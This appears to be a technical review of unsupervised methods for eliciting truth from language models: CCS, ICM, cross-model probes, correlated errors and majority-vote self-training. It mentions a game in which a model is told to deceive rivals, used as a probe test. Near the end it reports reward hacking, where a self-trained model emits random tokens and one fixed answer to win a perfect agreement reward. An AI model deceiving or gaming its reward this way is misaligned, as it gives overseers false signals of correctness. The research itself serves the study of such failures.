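The experiments with random words and stated opinions show that all three methods can miss the truth when another feature is prominent enough. Many CCS runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, although the words have nothing to do with film reviews. The experiment with an implied opinion gives weaker evidence, since only one method failed on one model, but it is the most realistic of the three experiments because the final text contains no opinion from Alice.

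The probes in the second experiment may have detected Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that the probes detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. Both explanations predict the same results.

### Why principal component analysis does about as well

PCA doesn't use the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, yet it was 70.1% accurate in Burns and colleagues' tests, only 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual examples more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

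Most of the separation of truth from other features seems to happen before either method starts. Normalization removes the average effect of the final word. The two texts in a pair share their topic, length and style, so subtracting one hidden state from the other largely cancels these. The remaining differences mostly concern how the answer fits the question, and on an ordinary question truth is plausibly the largest of them.

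The CCS loss then favors large differences too. Suppose a direction gives the "Yes" text a score of s and the "No" text a score of −s, with b = 0. Since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), the two probabilities sum to one whatever the direction measures, so the consistency term has no effect. The confidence term is σ(−|s|)², which falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to about 0.07 at s = 1 and about 0.002 at s = 3. Training can therefore reduce the loss fastest along directions that widely separate the two halves of each pair, which tend to be directions that PCA would also find.

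### The case that truth is prominent

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and still argue that truth is usually the most prominent feature in ordinary data. Burns and colleagues found that CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, though the results varied a lot. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues also got good results on unmodified IMDb prompts. Few real datasets can be split in half by an irrelevant word or opinion in each prompt.

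Some results without inserted features count against this defense. With T5-11B on DBpedia, CCS, PCA and k-means all did no better than chance, while logistic regression trained on correct labels solved the task, so the information was in the hidden states but wasn't prominent enough for the other methods to find. On TruthfulQA, the methods did poorly with Chinchilla-70B until Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. If a method depends on this kind of wording, there is no obvious way to choose the prompt without labels.

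Another version of the defense is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs may be internally consistent.

Adding more logical rules would therefore help only up to a point. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the loss from a single negation to many related statements, whose probabilities would have to be consistent with a proper probability distribution. This should exclude features as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the views of a character who reasons coherently from false premises.

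*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, so that features that distinguish the clusters have less influence. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with an inserted opinion, it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

They also tested the defense on data in which the rival feature occurs naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. They asked the model whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. The only exceptions were some combinations of many PCA directions. A probe trained on correct labels for an easier task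 failed in the same way, so the failure isn't specific to training without labels.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues took the idea in a new direction in 2025 with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It trains no probe. It searches for a complete set of labels for a dataset, then uses them to fine-tune the model or as examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues agree that many features can satisfy simple logical rules, and they add a second requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels D is

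U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I(D) counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high when the labels appear to follow a single concept that the model can recognize from the examples.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

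1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the labels so far. The example may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it still accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search, so that bad changes become less and less likely.

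The labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. A set with every label reversed should therefore score lower, so ICM, unlike CCS, doesn't need correct labels to choose the sign afterwards.

The table shows accuracy on new examples for Llama 3.1 models. The comparison labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label is one person's judgment of which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

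| | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The training signal explains only part of the gap between ICM and CCS, because CCS fits a linear probe to a fixed model, whereas ICM's labels change the model or its prompt. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

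In another comparison, they randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The model did worse with these than with ICM's labels. They suggest this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, including where that understanding is wrong. This fit helps draw out a concept the model already has, but it also makes the labels' errors systematic, and a probe or model learns systematic errors more readily than random ones.

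*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates ICM's score to the probability that a model gives to a whole set of labels. That probability is a product in which each label depends on the ones before it. ICM's score is a sum in which each label depends on all the others, a common shortcut in statistical physics when the full probability takes too much computation. When the two agree, ICM finds roughly the set of labels to which the model gives the highest probability as a whole, and that set is correct only if the model's concept of the task is correct.

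Wen and colleagues demonstrated one limit of ICM with an invented preference. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. They also found that the logical rules matter less than mutual predictability. Removing the rules made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but it made the method fail on Alpaca, where the search almost always ended with the same label on every example.

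### Later tests of coherence

Much simpler methods come close to ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put examples with random labels into the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A large part of ICM's gain may therefore come from showing the model what the task looks like.

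ICM's result of 90.9% on TruthfulQA is also flawed, because it partly depends on outside labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The check forces these four to share a label, so if the model recognizes one as wrong, the other three are also labeled "False".

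Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. A researcher without correct labels couldn't tell when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained models on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. Correct labels then raised accuracy by around 10 points, while their simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They didn't test ICM with this many examples.

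ICM takes a lot of compute, so Canavan and colleagues substituted repeated rounds of prompting and tested this method alongside CCS and PCA. In one test, each prompt contained two solutions to a mathematics problem and a remark that a professor favored one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the punctuation changed and less than 2 when the verb tense changed, which suggests that the loss depends on how prominent the competing feature is.

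The methods also failed to distinguish questions that have a correct answer from questions that don't. On the mixture of mathematics solutions and political value statements described earlier, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. Identical score distributions for the two kinds of text would give 50%, and a good method should come close to 100%. No label-free method reached 60%, even though some separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A political opinion could therefore get a truth score about as extreme as a correct calculation's.

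*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) puts the same property to use. It uses ICM with Llama-3.1-70B to predict how different personas would answer opinion questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, where the personas include people from Turkey, Jordan and Nigeria, ICM's labels led to an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 71.2% for the personas' actual answers. On OpinionQA, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The gains were uneven, with no significant improvement for Nigeria and a decline for Brazil. Still, one method recovered many sets of opinions that can't all be true. Farquhar and colleagues expected this of consistency methods, since each persona's views can be internally coherent.

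### When truth and another target coincide

Correct labels don't remove this ambiguity if truth coincides with something else throughout the training data. On the ally trials of the secret-bit game described earlier (Jayabahu, September 2026), the true bit is always the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the probe that scored 0.006 for truth on these trials scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

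Accuracy on more data of the same kind can't establish whether a probe tracks truth either. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using prompts with different wordings, and compared two probes on rival trials with one of those wordings. The first probe was trained on ally trials with the same wording, and the second on ally trials with a different wording. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

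The game is simpler than the problem a truthfulness probe has to solve, because the prompt states the secret bit and a probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But in this version the models deceived rivals less reliably, and Jayabahu couldn't reproduce the near-zero score.

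Training on rival trials worked because their labels gave the true bit, but CCS has no such labels. In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, Alice's random opinion was wrong on about half of the reviews, so truth and the rival feature differed on many training examples. Training on these examples with the consistency loss couldn't separate the two features, because a probe for either Alice's opinion or the review's sentiment can bring the loss to zero.

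## Misconceptions shared between models and their training data

False beliefs can be coherent, so logical rules don't expose them. They can also be common in the human-written text that language models learn from, so a model may repeat one in every answer. An agreement label will then mark that belief "true". Consulting a second model might reveal the mistake, unless that model learned it from similar text.

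### How a superstition becomes a "true" label

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters gave a true but useless reply, while the version with 175 billion answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Suppose that 90% of the answers to this question in a model's training text wrongly mention bad luck. A base model that fits the text well will put about 90% of its probability on that meaning. If it answers nine times at temperature 1, there is a 99% chance that at least six answers will mention bad luck, which is enough for PINOSE to label those answers "true". The semantic entropy will also be zero or close to it.

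Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. A better fit to the training text makes them more likely, unlike mistakes that come from incomplete learning, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123. This would explain why larger models were generally less truthful in the 2021 tests. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions wasn't the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores, so comparing a model's answers to different wordings probably wouldn't expose most of these falsehoods.

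But the benchmark's questions don't all produce consistent errors. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped only those it answered correctly in every sample, so the 437 that remained include some it sometimes got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with two options per question, partly because models could succeed on the old one by picking the odd one out. A probe trained on the benchmark's own answers might exploit similar cues, which is another reason for caution about the high TruthfulQA scores reported earlier.

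The relationship with model size has changed too, and the most capable models now often score highest. Later training can evidently correct many well-known misconceptions, though lesser-known ones may be harder to correct. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of the consistent errors they counted, but they did not test this.

### Truth as agreement with the majority of the training data

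The way hidden states represent truth may have the same weakness. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use "truth" to mean consistency with the majority of the training data. They propose that models learn to represent it because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If statements cluster this way, a model that detects one falsehood can predict the following text better by expecting another.

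They test the idea in a toy world where every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that can't tell which kind of text it is reading has to hedge when it predicts the last token. With many possible attributes, recognizing the kind of text reduces the average loss on that token by

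−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This is 0.69 nats when half of the texts are true and 0.056 when 99% are.

A transformer with one layer can make this distinction by comparing the text with its memory. Let s₁ be the vector for the subject in the text and s₂ the vector for the subject that the stated attribute belongs to. Let a₁ be the output vector for the attribute the model has memorized for the subject, and a₂ the one for the attribute in the text. In the simplest version of the model, the layer computes a sum proportional to

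−α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + β₁a₁ − β₂a₂,

where the four coefficients are positive. If the text matches the memory, s₁ equals s₂ and a₁ equals a₂, so the terms partly cancel. With every coefficient equal to 1, the sum has a length of 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. The model then rescales its hidden state to a fixed length, a standard step called normalization. After a match there is less to scale down, so the next prediction becomes more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, normalization also makes true and false texts separable by a linear probe, which they are not without it.

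In a version where the model learned all its parameters and 99% of the texts were true, it memorized the attributes within 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on simple English statements also memorized before a probe could separate true from false.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event labeled false may come from an accurate report that it did not happen. Better evidence comes from Llama-3-8B, which assigned the correct attribute about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

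The toy model compares an attribute with the one it memorized, which is the most frequent one in its training data, and doesn't check either against the world. If the most frequent answer is a misconception, the same calculation should therefore classify it as a match. A probe trained on correct labels could learn this feature from ordinary facts, where the most frequent answer is correct, and then classify misconceptions as true. Including enough misconceptions labeled "false" in the probe's training set would penalize that mistake, but agreement labels can't provide those examples.

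The clustering hypothesis suggests how a model might recognize some popular falsehoods. The claim that the moon landing was a hoax may appear often, but mostly near other false claims, and a model could learn from this that it is likely false. The superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck appears in all sorts of text, so its surroundings would help less. This is an extrapolation, since the toy world draws false attributes at random and no particular falsehood ever becomes common.

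### A second model's hidden states

Different models might have absorbed different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. They used this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe learns to detect errors from the verifier's hidden states. The final score is

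(1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂,

where s₁ is the score from the first model's probe, s₂ is the score from the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on validation data. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B for the other three models and Llama-3.1-70B for Qwen2.5-14B itself.

| AUROC on consistent errors | SciQ, own probe | SciQ, both probes | TriviaQA, own probe | TriviaQA, both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
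| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The average gain was about 0.06 on consistent errors and 0.03 on inconsistent ones. When the probes came from one dataset and the test questions from the other, the gain on consistent errors was about 0.08.

Much of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and adding Qwen's own probe raised the score only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the answering model's hidden states contributed nothing. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence that two models complement each other. Its probe scored 0.813 and Qwen2.5-7B's scored 0.825, but together they scored 0.845. But averaging two noisy probes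 on the same model might also have helped a little, and Tan and colleagues don't report that control.

Both probes in this method learn from known correct answers. Training them on another model's agreement labels, as in the PINOSE experiments, wouldn't correct a misconception the two models share.

### What a model's own hidden states add

If a second model's hidden states are so useful, the first model's may contain little that is specific to it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states taken at the end of the question from either that model or another. On the full test sets, probes trained on the model's own hidden states did not consistently perform better than probes trained on another model's.

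The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe can therefore do well by detecting whether the other model would succeed. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 50 of those questions are the same. The second model's correctness alone would then predict the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79.

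To remove this clue, Ashuach and colleagues kept the trained probes and tested them only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On the three factual datasets, the model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers and generally grew from there. There was no such advantage in mathematics. One plausible reason is that the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem itself, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorized.

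On factual questions, a model's own probe has a small advantage over the other model's probe. In a later comparison that added Qwen3-32B, the reported differences imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs between about 0.49 and 0.57 on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. Part of their advantage may arise because the other model's probe predicts that model's own success, and on these questions one model is right when the other is wrong. The test also excludes every question that both models get wrong, so it can't show whether hidden states reveal a shared misconception.

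### Evidence that models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes directly, using the published answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and architecture.

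Faulty answer keys could explain some of the trend with accuracy. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up more of their apparent errors, and two good models will give the same correct answer to those questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Their measure is

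κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the observed agreement between two models and e is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would agree on a right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so e is 0.653. If the models actually agree on 80% of answers, κ is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

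Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model gains less from training on a weaker model's labels when the two make similar mistakes. The correlation was −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. They trained whole models rather than probes, but the result suggests that training a probe on another model's labels would help least where the models share misconceptions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the GPQA-Diamond audit mentioned earlier, focused on confident errors and also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%). A comparison that accounted for each model's preference for certain option letters predicted 38%. The figures were 67% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the last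 difference could be chance. Both providers' models usually repeated these wrong answers across samples. The counts are very small, and some of the questions may have incorrect answer keys.

More recent models show the same pattern on finance questions. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 questions, 3.5 times the 45 they expected if the models' errors were independent. The expected 45 appears to include shared errors of every kind, and there were 282 of those, so the dependence is probably stronger than the 3.5 ratio suggests.

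### Why the overlap figures differ

Tan and colleagues' 9.6% seems to contradict the other results, but the studies count different things.

| | Questions counted | What counts as overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model is consistently wrong | The other consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 60% |
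| Ding | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 50% to 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All | Both models are consistently wrong | 3.7% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | All | Both right or both wrong | 75% to 80% |

Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions, and a second, better model gets 60 of them right. Of the other 40, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 24, and on 10 of those it does so in every sample. Tan and colleagues' method would report 10% (10 of 100), while Kim and colleagues' would report 60% (24 of 40).

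Overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and r is 0.3, the models share 3.7% of the false claims, which is 37% of each one's errors. If the second model's rate falls to 5%, it shares only about 25% of the first model's errors, although the correlation is unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so its accuracy may explain part of the low overlap.

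The question format matters here, as it does when one model repeats an error. Tan and colleagues used open questions, on which wrong answers are less likely to match than on multiple-choice questions.

Tan and colleagues' figure is the relevant one for someone who accepts a label only if both models repeat the same answer, because it measures how many consistent errors would pass that check. But it comes from one pair of models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If each was consistently wrong on about 5% of the shared finance questions, as in the study as a whole, then roughly 70% of each model's consistent errors fell on questions where the other was also consistently wrong.

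Choosing models from different families seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of probes trained on correctness labels, using 15 open models. For probes based on the difference between average hidden states, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic regression probes, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reading hidden states instead of outputs reduced shared errors mainly by making each judgement more accurate, not by making the errors more independent.

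### Documents and checked answers

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts can't be told apart from correct ones without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabeled verdicts aren't enough to determine how often this happens, so measuring it requires information from outside the models.

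Retrieved documents can help correct a shared misconception when one of them is authoritative. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources rather than relying on consensus. A statute can settle a question about what it requires, but a search for the effects of smashing a mirror is more likely to return pages that repeat the superstition. Lin and colleagues warned in 2021 that retrieval helps only if models avoid unreliable sources.

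Checking a small set of answers takes human effort, but it can measure errors that the other methods miss. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such a set to estimate the number of consistent errors before relying on agreement in a new subject. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of models against known answers when one model grades another, because a grader marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. The sample should be drawn at random from the model's unanimous answers. If 20% of those are wrong, a sample of 200 will usually give an estimate within six percentage points of the true rate.

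Checked answers can also be added to the probe's training set, which would give it examples of consistent errors labeled "false". Agreement labels don't provide these. None of these studies measures how many such examples a probe would need. The checkers must also not share the misconception. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of their questions. The researcher disagreed with them on 7%, and they suspected that some of those disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

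## Feeding the model's own labels back into its training

Researchers can use a model's agreement labels to train a probe, to test a probe, or to train the model itself. All three uses are circular, because they treat the model's own answers as evidence that its answers are right. Wrong labels can mislead a probe in training or make a poor probe look good in a test, but they can make the model wrong more often only if it is trained on them.

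### Three kinds of circularity

PINOSE and the semantic entropy probes take their labels from a fixed model. The probes learn the model's existing errors, but training them doesn't make the model err more often, because its weights stay the same. Qwen3-8B, for example, would still repeat a wrong answer on 19% of FinQA questions no matter how many probes a researcher trained on its labels.

The same model can also supply the labels for the test. The probe in the earlier FinQA example, which reproduced Qwen3-8B's agreement labels perfectly, would have an AUROC of 1 instead of 0.64 if those labels also served as the answer key. Testing this way hides the probe's errors, though it doesn't damage the model or the probe. It can also lead a researcher to make a bad choice of layer for the probe, because the layer with the best score would be the one that best represents confidence. The papers that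 introduced PINOSE and semantic entropy probes avoided the problem by testing against known answers.

In a feedback loop, the labels or the probe's scores are used to train the model, which then produces the next labels. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the loop can make it the only answer the model gives. In the simplest case, the loop does no harm on questions where the right answer is already the most likely, so it can still raise accuracy on average.

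### Two possible answers and nine votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. It answers nine times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The label is right if at least five of the nine answers are right, which has a probability of

Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. Now suppose that each round of training moves the model to the accuracy of its own majority vote, so that this probability becomes the next p.

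| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, question A | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |
| Chance of a right answer, question B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that all nine answers agree, either question | 1% | 6% | 56% | 99.9% |

The model ends up almost certain of its answers to both questions, but only one answer is right. Agreement is the same for both questions at every stage, so measuring it doesn't reveal that the model is getting worse on question B.

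Rising agreement also makes the labels less informative. Suppose that half of a model's questions start at 0.95 and the other half at 0.40, and that an answer is labeled "true" only if all nine agree. At the start, all nine agree on 63% of the first half and 1% of the second, so about 98% of the unanimous answers are right. After three rounds, nearly every question has a unanimous answer (u and v have both risen to almost 1), and only half of those answers are right. A probe trained on these labels would have almost no examples labeled "false", and the labels would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

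More votes would not help on question B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the chance of a wrong majority label into two parts. For questions with two possible answers, it is

U = B + (1 − 2B) · V,

where B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and V is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer. With nine votes, V is 0.27 for both questions, so the label is wrong 27% of the time on question A and 73% of the time on question B. With 99 votes, V falls to about 0.02, and the label is wrong about 2% and 98% of the time. Extra votes remove sampling noise, but they make a wrong majority more certain to win. Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to identify a wrong majority without outside supervision.

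Actual training moves a model in many small steps and usually involves more than two answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes gradual training on a single question, where the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample matches it. An answer with probability pᵢ then gets a reward of pᵢ, and the average reward is Σpᵢ². On question A, the average is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the answer at 0.60 gains probability and the one at 0.40 loses it. Hwang and Hwang prove that, unless something pushes the model to keep its answers varied, it almost always ends up committed to the answer that was most likely at the start, even if that answer began with a probability well below half.

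### Gains from training on majority votes

The experiments on feedback loops train language models, not probes. They are still relevant to agreement-trained probes because the training signal is the same.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to test questions without using the answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of these solutions, each of which gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The updated model produces the labels for the next round. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result is close to that of training on the correct answers to the same problems.

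These gains are surprising because the labels for AIME 2024 were initially right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten samples give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The label is 3, which is wrong, but eight of the ten wrong answers differ from it and correctly get no reward. At the start of training, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

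That 92% is only about 5 points higher than the score from giving every answer a reward of 0. Because the model was right only 12.9% of the time, those rewards would have been correct about 87% of the time, yet they would have taught the model nothing. The explanation also depends on wrong answers differing from one another. When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong label makes every reward wrong. Results were weaker on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% and five other models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points.

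Some of the improvement on mathematics probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels (25.9%) than on the second hardest (32.5%). Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training shortened them to 624. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) also cites a study in which random or deliberately incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen models at mathematics but largely failed on other model families. Gains in Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that the labels were good. But majority votes also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

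The toy case can't account for all of the gains, because it treats each question separately. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, another set of competition problems, its single answers were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its initial majority vote. If training had only taught the model to give its most common initial answer to each question, its single answers should have been about as accurate as that vote. What the model learned from some questions must have helped it with others.

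### Collapse to one answer

Longer training can reverse the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its 32 answers to each problem, then tested it on other problems. At its best, the model roughly doubled its accuracy. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. A model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

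The agreement reward rose suddenly just as accuracy collapsed. The model then answered almost every problem with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This earns a perfect reward without any mathematics, since all 32 answers match. The model also lost right answers on questions where the majority was right, which the toy case does not predict. A model uses the same weights for every question, so it can learn a shortcut that produces agreement on all of them.

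The collapse didn't occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model only on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model still came to give the same answer each time it tried a given problem, for nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. Once its answers to a problem are unanimous, they all get the same reward and the training signal disappears. A large dataset keeps providing new problems on which the model can gain by becoming more consistent, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this pushes it toward the shortcut. With or without the collapse, agreement labels from the trained model would be "true" for almost every answer.

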